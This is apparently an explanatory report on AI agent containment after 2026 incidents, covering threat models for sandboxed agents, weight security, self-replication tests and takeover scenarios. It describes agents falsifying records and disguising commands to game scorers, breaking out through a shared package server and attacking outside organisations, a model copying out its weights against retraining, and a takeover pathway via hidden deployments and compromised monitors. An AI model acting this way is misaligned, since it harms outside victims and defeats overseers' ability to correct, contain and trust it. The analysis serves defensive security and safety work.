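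The diagnosis also affects who is to blame. An operational failure is the fault of whoever set up the test, in this case Anthropic and Irregular. Misalignment is the responsibility of the company that trained the model, so Anthropic's second explanation reflected worse on it than its first. In July the company had promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which let it start work before settling who was at fault.

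Other decisions have to be made before investigators establish what the system knew and intended, and don't depend on what they find. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and notified the affected organisations about six weeks before it published its fuller assessment of what the models knew. The victims needed to replace stolen passwords and check their systems regardless of whether the intruder had been malicious, biased or honestly mistaken.

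The same goes for closing the path an agent used and for monitoring the next test. AISI (2026) investigated the model's alignment separately from its work on containment, and says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He said their shared failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. That slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Responders could have stopped the run that day without knowing what the agents believed.

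## The threat model: the confined system as a possible attacker

Before a run begins, security teams try to make decisions like the one OpenAI faced on 27 June. They write a threat model, which describes what they are protecting, who might attack it, how an attacker could reach it and what the consequences would be. When the confined program is an AI agent, the team has to treat the agent itself as a possible attacker, but doesn't have to settle why the agent might attack. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for programming agents, assumes an adversary with full control inside the sandbox and treats the reason it turned hostile as "immaterial". An agent tricked by a malicious web page can send the same commands as one that is cheating on a test.

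### Four questions

Most modern threat modelling works through four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) recommends them as a common language for a whole business.

To establish what they are working on, engineers draw the system and, as a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison instructs, identify its users, active components, data and trust boundaries. Trust boundaries are the places where information passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust. *SideKernel* draws two around an agent. The first is between the sandbox and its host machine, where the only threat is from the sandbox to the host. The second is between the sandbox and the network, where threats run both ways, because an outside page can corrupt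 the agent, and the agent can send out data or attack someone else.

In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel's Jose Rodrigo Sanchez Vicarte recommends that a team start with its assets, the things worth protecting, because attacks change too fast to keep a list of them current. This approach suits AI agents, which may attack in new ways. But a company that listed only what it owns would have missed most of the victims of 2026, who had no part in the tests.

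An agent can corrupt the test itself as well as harm outsiders, so the threat model proposed in *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) also covers attacks on the evidence. OpenAI's agents attempted such attacks in July. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had managed to disguise some of the commands it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may describe different records, but either way a team should not depend on a log that the agent can write to.

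The team decides whether to close, watch or accept each path. Singh and colleagues have testers record the "residual risk", which is the danger that remains despite the controls.

Finally, the team checks its own work. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* requires only "a good enough job", which is realistic because nobody can list every path an attacker could take. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, contains a threat model with specific pathways. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic amended it to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader of the first version could easily have trusted the monitoring too much.

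### Hostile code, dishonest employees and outside intruders

Malware analysts run a suspicious program on an isolated machine, record what it does and wipe the machine afterwards. They don't trust the program, and the isolation has to hold however it behaves. That is a good starting attitude towards an AI agent. Schneier made a related comparison when he asked how OpenAI's incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

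An agent's behaviour is harder to predict than malware's. A malicious program's instructions are in its code, so an expert can work out what it would do on a future date, though this may take weeks. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on another sandbox, describes an agent's behaviour as "generated, not known in advance". Nobody can read the model weights as a list of instructions, and the agent's next command depends on the text it has just received. A malware laboratory can also cut every connection because it only needs a record of the program's behaviour, whereas an agent may need some connections to do its work.

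*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) starts from the personnel security definition of an insider, a trusted person who exploits legitimate access in ways that could cause harm, and argues that it works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The revised definition fits AISI's July exercise well, since the agents misused internet access that the testers had granted.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that an insider need not be working for anyone else. It compares a badly trained agent to an employee who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The survey also claims that no test before release can detect such an agent. This is true only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly in every test, whereas the agents of 2026 misbehaved during tests.

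Employers also rely on deterrence. Most people take into account that they may lose their job, reputation or freedom if they steal. An agent has no career to protect, and although OpenAI's agents tried hard to avoid a failing score, this led them to falsify their records instead of keeping to the rules. The law can punish only the people and companies responsible for an agent. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law that prosecutors had used against Morris.

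Many companies require a second employee to approve risky actions, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that this protection is weaker when AI agents fill both roles. Models trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots, and one deceptive input may fool both.

Defences against outside intruders avoid some of these problems. According to *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, companies such as Facebook control their users mainly through fixed, automated restrictions that should hold whatever a user does. These restrictions don't require the company to judge anyone's character. Agents also resemble intruders because they can fail often and still succeed, as the security company Recorded Future notes about the July attack in *The Hugging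 Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

An agent starts inside the system, with a working login and permission to run programs, whereas an intruder has to find a way in. Gekker and colleagues point out that an agent may not need instructions from outside, which would remove the traffic that often reveals a hacked machine. It can also work at machine speed and run thousands of equally capable probes in parallel without tiring. Gekker and colleagues mainly discuss agents that a human or another AI has directed to attack, but they say that most of the same work would help against an agent acting alone.

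They conclude that agents combine the difficulties of defending against insiders and outsiders, since agents have an employee's broad access and can act on a far larger scale. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of security testing they recommend, but the incidents at OpenAI support this conclusion.

Agents have weaknesses too. Without human help, an agent cannot plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a locked door or read a password in a paper notebook. The developer owns the machines, can read much of the agent's reasoning and can switch off every copy if someone decides to in time.

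### The flaw that nobody knows about

The central assumption in a threat model for agents is that the system may find an unknown flaw in its sandbox. A sandbox is software, and software contains undiscovered flaws. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of bugs in operating systems, browsers and other common programs, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reported that 99% of them had no fix yet.

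*How scary is Claude Mythos* infers that the model could probably break out of any software sandbox that gave it enough access to be useful. That goes beyond the evidence, because a model can find many bugs across many products without finding one in a particular sandbox before the run ends. A threat model needs only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out an escape. For each component, the team asks what an agent would gain if that component failed.

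A sandbox's security often depends on systems outside it. An agent that exploits a package server can use the server's internet connection, as OpenAI's agents did, so the server is part of the boundary even if the engineers' diagram shows it outside. So is anything the server can reach, directly or through other machines. Lampson's rule of transitivity applies here too, and OpenAI now warns of "transitive paths" through shared services, cloud systems and private network links.

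A path of this kind may not require an unknown flaw. On 26 May, OpenAI gave some agents in an unrelated experiment access to web content through a central service with its own controls. The agents found login tokens that strangers had left exposed, set up a relay on Hugging Face's website and sent further requests through it. They turned a connection that OpenAI had permitted into much broader access.

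If a team assumed that the firewall, the hypervisor and the processor could all have unknown flaws at once, it could never run a test, so it has to decide how many failures to plan for. A modest standard is that the failure of any one product should not put an agent on the internet. OpenAI's July sandbox did not meet this standard, because exploiting Artifactory was enough to get an agent online.

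### What OpenAI tells others to stop assuming

Before July, OpenAI designed the network controls for its research sandboxes to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and connections to forbidden destinations, and to show what a model was doing on the network. The company says it balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Those aims cover an agent that contacts the wrong website but barely address agents that message each other or take over the package store.

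OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. In its technical report, it tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by human attention and coordination. Agents can persist across tasks and build on each other's discoveries. They can also combine flaws, credentials and permissions into a route that a team might miss if it assessed each weakness separately.

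Security teams often score flaws one at a time and fix the worst first, so a minor one can stay open for months. OpenAI's warning suggests that this is unsafe when an attacker has time to try every combination of flaws. The company says agents may also find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, or attack the security controls themselves. It tells teams to keep retesting their protections because routine changes can open new gaps. It also expects attackers outside AI laboratories to assemble groups of agents deliberately, and considers this a credible near-term threat.

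OpenAI has an interest in presenting July as a turning point for everyone, because that makes its own failures look less avoidable. Some of them were ordinary security mistakes, such as a login that all the agents shared and a publicly known kernel flaw that nobody had patched. A traditional threat model that distrusted the package store would have covered much of what happened. OpenAI concedes that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But the warning about human attention matters. Many obscure weaknesses have done no harm only because no person thought it worth a week's work to look for them.

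### A thousand agents and one package server

Suppose a developer wants to give a hacking test to 1,000 agents at once. Each agent has its own sandbox, with 20 sandboxes on each of 50 host machines. The sandboxes have no internet access, but all of them can fetch software from one package server, which downloads new packages from the internet. A contractor wrote the tasks and configured the network. The developer has switched off the model's safeguards, and some tasks may be impossible.

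The assets to protect include the developer's internal network, the passwords and keys stored there, and the model weights. They also include the contents of the package server, because other teams install software from it. The test answers, the scorer and the logs need protection too, because tampering with them would invalidate the test results. So do other people's computers, even though the developer doesn't own them.

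For each path out, the team writes down what the design takes for granted and what an agent would gain if that proved false.

| Path out | What the design assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service | The package server only hands out software. | Agents use the server's internet connection, or plant code that other teams install. |
| Host machine | No agent can exploit a flaw in the barrier between its sandbox and the host. | One agent controls 20 sandboxes and can reach whatever the host can reach. |
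| Stored credentials | Nothing an agent can read will unlock anything outside the sandbox. | The agent logs in elsewhere as a legitimate user, without exploiting any flaw. |
| Other agents | Each run is separate from the rest. | One agent's discovery becomes available to all 1,000. |
| Contractor | The contractor closed every connection that the developer believes is closed. | Agents are online from the start, with no barrier to break and perhaps no alarm. |
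| People | Staff check a request before acting on it. | An engineer opens the boundary for the agent, using legitimate authority. |

The package server deserves the most attention because several of these paths involve it. It has an internet connection, it may hold credentials, and agents can find each other there. At OpenAI, according to Wijk and colleagues, agents noticed one another through traces of other agents' downloads. They could leave messages using only the permissions needed to install packages, so a reviewer looking for excessive permissions would have found none to remove.

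Communication also changes the arithmetic. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has one chance in 500 of finding a way out. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 86%

If the agents cannot communicate, an average of two escape. If the first to escape can tell all the others how it did so, the average could rise to about 865, because all 1,000 can then use the same method. Real copies of one model tend to try the same things, so their chances would not be independent. Measured rates vary so much between tests that they offer little help in choosing a starting figure.

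The developer may not be able to see how the contractor configured the network. In Sanchez Vicarte's method, teams quantify their assumptions about outside components, even ones they cannot inspect. Here the developer assumes that the network is closed, and can check this from inside a sandbox before any agent starts.

An agent can also combine these paths. It might find a password that another agent left on the package server, use it to log in to a host machine, and from there reach a network that no sandbox can reach directly. A team that accepted each risk separately might never have considered the whole route.

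### Talking a way out

An AI that cannot break through a firewall might still persuade staff to open it. Yudkowsky tested this kind of persuasion in two games in March and July 2002. In each, he played a confined AI in a private text chat, and another person played the gatekeeper, who could release it. If the AI was not released, he owed the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release the AI both times.

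Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time, and he recommends at least two hours. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated using a box to contain advanced AI and could not imagine how the AI would persuade them.

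He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they are weak even by that standard. There were only two games, a human played the AI, and the secrecy prevents anyone else from examining his arguments. The gatekeepers stood to lose a few dollars, while an engineer who released a dangerous agent would risk far more. *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* suggests that a gatekeeper might give in because of how news of the release would affect other people, but its writer admits it is hard to see how that argument would work for a real AI.

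AI players and gatekeepers each won some of the later games. Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Other players' accounts include *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. These players chose whether to take part and whether to publish, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their accounts.

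In some ways the game is harder for the AI than real life would be, because a real agent can use trickery and does not have to approach the most determined person in the building. Yudkowsky mentions that if security were lax enough, an AI could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone".

A commenter on the frustrating game hoped that AI safety researchers were not putting too much work into persuasion just because it was more stimulating than other defences. The events of 2026 give that concern some support. Mythos 5 used false identities and hidden code rather than a brilliant argument for its freedom, and users of Claude Code routinely approved most of its requests. Gekker and colleagues call it a systemic risk when tired reviewers approve whatever appears. For a threat model, it is enough that someone with the authority to open the boundary might do so without checking.

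### The proof that containment is impossible

Every boundary depends on assumptions, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021) that no general procedure can provide a mathematical guarantee of containment for a superintelligent system.

Their argument builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues then reason by contradiction:

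1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this, so Harm cannot exist.

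The paper defines containment as preventing a system from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allowing it to act otherwise. Containment in this sense requires a way to determine whether the system would cause harm. The paper also assumes that a superintelligent system could run any program, so the proof applies to it.

The proof is valid, but it concerns prediction, and a sandbox does not have to predict anything. An unplugged network cable carries no data, whatever the program would have used it for. The proof itself assumes this kind of isolation when it runs T without letting it affect the outside world. It rules out only a perfect filter, one that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one, and operators do not need one if they accept blocking some harmless actions. They can also end any run after a day, whereas the halting problem depends on programs that might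 run forever.

The theorem rules out a checker that can always tell whether a program written by an agent is safe to run, but a checker that leaves some programs undecided is still possible.

Engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical method, to prove that one particular program has a desired property. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think it cannot work for a superintelligent system that takes the state of the world as its input.

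That is a serious objection to proofs about the AI itself, but engineers can instead try to prove properties of the equipment around it. Gekker and colleagues suggest verifying that an agent cannot upload more than a specified amount of data to outside networks. Such a proof would not help if nobody had configured the controls, as in Irregular's tests.

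## What could be lost if a system got out

A proven limit on how much data an agent can upload would protect some assets much better than others. It could keep a large model's weights, which may fill terabytes, on the developer's machines, but it would not stop the agent from sending out a password. A security team therefore has to ask how much harm each loss would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

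The table runs from the least to the most severe loss, judged mainly by how hard it would be to recover.

| Possible loss | State of the evidence | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to outside organisations | Observed in 2026 | Mostly, though not the exposure of private data |
| Takeover of the developer's own systems | Observed in 2026 | Yes, once the developer notices |
| Theft of the model weights | People have leaked weights; agents have copied them in tests | No |
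| Copies running beyond the developer's reach | Demonstrated in tests, against easy targets | Only by finding every copy |
| Tampering with research or with later models | Argued for | Only if the developer learns which results to distrust |
| General loss of control over AI systems | Argued for | By definition, there is no clear way back |

### Damage that has already happened

The break-ins of 2026 left outside organisations with deleted records, stolen passwords and exposed code. The victims could change the passwords and rebuild the servers, but nobody can make data private again after a stranger has copied it.

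A takeover of the developer's own machines can lead to bigger losses. The timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* includes a July episode in which agents working on a test gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. An intruder with the same access and a different aim might have looked for model weights or altered another team's experiments.

### A copy that nobody can recall

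*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights need special protection. The weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief could also use the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

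A developer that discovers its model's weights have been stolen can't take them back. The thief can copy the file any number of times, so even if one server is seized, other copies may exist elsewhere. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day. The cases were a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024.

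RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
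| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out a first version of detailed requirements for level 5, though a developer would still have to build a data centre that meets them.

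RAND had human attackers in mind, and an AI agent does not fit neatly on its scale. At level 3, defenders must assume that an attacker may be an insider, may hold zero-days or may have studied the system longer than the people who built it. That description fits OpenAI's agents in July reasonably well. RAND associates large stocks of zero-days with the state-backed groups at level 4, and a model that can find thousands of software bugs may soon have such a stock. But an agent cannot physically break into a building, so a developer worried only about its own models could skip some of the guards and locks. RAND also listed incorrect configuration among the ways an attacker can bypass security altogether. Several companies' models got out through an open connection belonging to Irregular, which is now run by Dan Lahav, one of the RAND report's six authors.

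The size of the weights helps the defenders. RAND's level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding them. If that limit were one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A monitor has a good chance of noticing a transfer that lasts eleven days, but RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on transfer speed. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate use without stopping theft.

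A developer's research methods are harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The NanoGPT entry that OpenAI's long-running model posted was a small loss of this kind, and no cap on upload size would have prevented it.

As far as the published accounts show, no agent stole its developer's weights in any of the 2026 incidents.

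### What a system would need to run copies of itself

An agent that escapes its sandbox usually still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can stop it by switching them off. That would no longer be enough if the agent could set up copies of itself elsewhere. METR named this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Such an agent would have to obtain its weights, find computers able to run them, pay for or steal those computers, and keep the copies running while people tried to shut them down.

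The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested these abilities separately. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task groups. RepliBench counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93^10). Separate scores are also a poor guide to how often a system would complete the whole sequence. If it had an even chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

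In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a language model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The success rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025), 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). Among OpenAI's models, it was 0% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-5.4.

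Most of the improvement between the last two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, was in moving the weights and getting the copy running. Opus 4.5 already hacked the target and gained full control of it in every run it did not refuse, but it usually failed at these later steps, where Opus 4.6 did much better. Developers are unlikely to hold this ability back, because installing a large model is routine engineering that they want their agents to do well.

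These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures lowers its score to 15% and Opus 4.6's to 72%. Neither model copied itself, because their weights are on company servers that were not part of the test. Both instead installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Qwen models copied their own weights, and one small enough to run on a single graphics processor succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

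Air and colleagues then let that small model spread. Starting from one prompt, it broke into a machine, installed a copy of itself and passed the instructions on to the copy, which did the same to the next machine. The chain covered four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it.

A chain like this becomes an outbreak only if each copy produces, on average, more than one other before somebody shuts it down. In separate tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At 6%, each copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines to replace itself. Real machines would also be harder to take over, because each test target had one simple flaw, no defences, stored login details and enough computing power to run the model, and the agent knew where to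 find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication on the open internet is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors, which they did not test.

### How far the agents of 2026 got

The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about each step outside a laboratory. For a leading commercial model, the hardest step is obtaining the weights, because the developer keeps them away from the sandbox. An escaped agent could get around this by installing a public model and giving it the same instructions, though the result would be a less capable successor, not a copy. In a few of the Palisade runs, agents decided on their own to download Qwen's weights from Hugging Face rather than copy them from the first machine.

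OpenAI's agents found a computer to use as an outside base by taking over a customer's application on Modal. The small Qwen model needs only one processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. Running a leading model takes far more equipment, often specialised.

Even that may be more than an agent can raise. Claude Mythos 5 spent part of its run looking for money to pay for a phone number and found none. This was a single attempt by an agent that also had other tasks, but it is a reason to question the assumption that an escaped system would quickly become rich.

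The July agents did not have to avoid shutdown for most of their attack, which faded once many of them stopped together on 12 July. Copies on other people's machines could not all be shut down from one place. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite the security company Mandiant's finding that organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. But copying a model means moving a lot of data (119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model), and running it keeps a processor busy. Both leave traces.

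### Would a system try to copy itself?

The Palisade agents copied a model because they were instructed to. There is less evidence that a system would do so without being told. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models in several settings, including one where an agent had to keep a service running as demand changed. A large Llama model started extra copies in 80% of runs and a large Qwen model in all of them, while the smallest models in both families never did. The large Qwen model always exceeded three copies. But extra copies are a sensible response to heavy demand, and the agents were using computers they had access to, so the result shows poor restraint more than a goal of spreading.

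In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and his colleagues found behavior closer to self-preservation. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke this. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models' success rate on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

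Developers have paid less formal attention to replication as models have become better at it. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. There is a case for this as long as the weights stay out of reach, since a system can't copy weights it can't reach, however skilled it is.

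### Tampering with research and with later models

A system could also do serious harm without leaving the company. Suppose a developer uses a model to write tests for its successor and sort the successor's training data. If the model quietly weakened the tests, the developer would release the successor with false confidence. If it altered the data, the successor might acquire the same flaw and later pass it on. People could catch this only by checking the work, and they delegate such work largely to avoid checking it themselves. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a post by a researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that deliberate sabotage could be catastrophic even from a system well short of superintelligence.

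No one has published a case of an agent doing this, but some events at OpenAI involved similar mechanisms. Agents replaced a trusted software package in Artifactory with their own. Later agents may also have learned from the first message board, during training, that such boards were useful, though nobody had planned this.

In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or its customers' work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

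METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and remove them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

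The two assessments are compatible, because a small rogue deployment would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. METR acknowledges weaknesses in its report. Any company could have dropped out silently, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly defensible nor important.

The July attack fits the forecast fairly well. The agents' joint project ran for days without OpenAI's knowledge, though they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense because OpenAI had launched them. The project was also not robust, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

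### What "loss of control" means

In the worst case, people could no longer correct or stop AI systems at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of independent experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It found that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level such a scenario would require, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

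That assessment dates from February, before the year's worst incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in August, still describes the evidence as concerning "specific component capabilities" rather than an ability to cause full loss of control. It adds that systems sometimes use the abilities they have to undermine control. It also says control could be lost without an escape, if people handed it over gradually or someone deliberately released a highly autonomous system.

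An incident like the one at Hugging Face does not count as a loss of control in this sense, even a small one, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both recovered. It does show several of the components working together outside a laboratory test, which capability scores and replication tests cannot show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may produce bad policy and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

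### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who studied the July attack, wrote in a personal Substack essay that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. She was comparing it with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make its own work pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were running joint projects. Some sacrificed their own results for the group, and many tried to falsify their records.

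Cotra also described how the remaining steps might unfold. Agents would set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to detect it. They would recruit newer and more capable models and try to make them loyal to the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden group would come to effectively run the company and the development of later systems. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the group could seize power outright. In late August, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first of these steps, a hidden deployment, within about six months.

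There are good reasons to doubt that July was so close. The agents were pursuing a test score, and their main coordinator dropped Hugging Face, a far more valuable target, when it didn't help them get one. The published accounts describe no attempt by the agents to copy themselves out, so they remained dependent on OpenAI's machines to the end. A group trying to take power would have had to care about both keeping valuable targets and becoming independent of OpenAI's machines.

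The percentage is also hard to interpret, because Cotra offered it as a feeling about distance, not as a probability, and nobody knows how long the remaining steps are. Agents had shown that they could cooperate and break into systems, but this is weak evidence that they could complete the later steps, which require staying hidden from companies and governments for months and influencing the training of models that do not yet exist.

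Cotra replies to the point about motive that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. Agents that wanted to hide from human investigators could have used the techniques they aimed at the automated scorer, because both read the same records. This is her strongest argument, because it requires only a change of aim, and training had already changed the agents' aims in ways OpenAI did not intend. It does not settle whether training would produce an aim that lasted beyond a single test.

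The evidence about motive is less reliable than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the investigators' reading. Platformer quotes them as admitting they cannot rule out that the model "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture", though they noticed no specific lie. If the model did slant its account in the agents' favour, the reassuring findings would be the ones to doubt.

METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of rogue deployments in late 2026. A second assessment would test the first step of Cotra's argument more directly than further debate about July.

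## Why the risk is judged unacceptable, and the case against that judgment

A developer deciding whether to run another hacking test has to judge whether it can accept the chance of another escape and the harm one could do. It can make that judgment without settling how close the July attack came to a takeover. Developers and security specialists who call that risk unacceptable are using a word that has a more exact meaning in risk management than in conversation.

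### What risk managers mean by "unacceptable"

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012, treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, including harm to other organisations and to the country as a whole. NIST leaves each organisation to decide which levels and types of risk it will accept, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same figures without either miscalculating.

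Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is more definite. It set out its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended it to hazards in general. The framework has three regions, with rough guidelines for one person's yearly risk of death.

| Region | What HSE expects | Guideline for the yearly risk of death |
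|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable | Assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically | Between the other two regions |
| Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more, unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable | Below 1 in a million |

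None of these limits is zero, even for disasters. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based that figure on Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE (2025) says it is republishing the framework and does not intend to change its principles.

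An unacceptable risk is one that is too high for an organisation to tolerate without reducing it further. For AI agents, this means that developers may not carry on as before, but it does not require that no agent ever escape.

HSE's figures are for the risk of death, and nobody is known to have died in the incidents of 2026, so its reasons for being strict apply more directly than the figures do. HSE sets a limit ten times lower for the public, who have a risk imposed on them, than for workers. It asks for tougher measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm might be irreversible. It also accepts that society may refuse a risk because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely.

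### How security engineers already rate an escape

Security engineers treated sandbox escapes as serious long before AI agents existed. Many rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines a base score from 0 to 10 for each flaw.

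One of the measures behind that score is called Scope. CERT/CC's *Scope*, a reference page from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines scope as "changed" when a flaw lets an attacker affect resources beyond the privileges intended for the flawed component. The standard's wording, reproduced in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*, lists a sandbox environment among the mechanisms that set such limits. A flaw that lets a program escape its sandbox will therefore usually count as a change of scope.

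The change can move a flaw into a higher category. For example, an attacker with a foothold on a machine might be able to exploit a flaw easily, without special privileges or anybody's help, and gain complete control of the affected component. Under the version 3.1 formula, that flaw scores 8.4 ("high") if the damage stays inside the component and 9.3 ("critical") if it spreads further.

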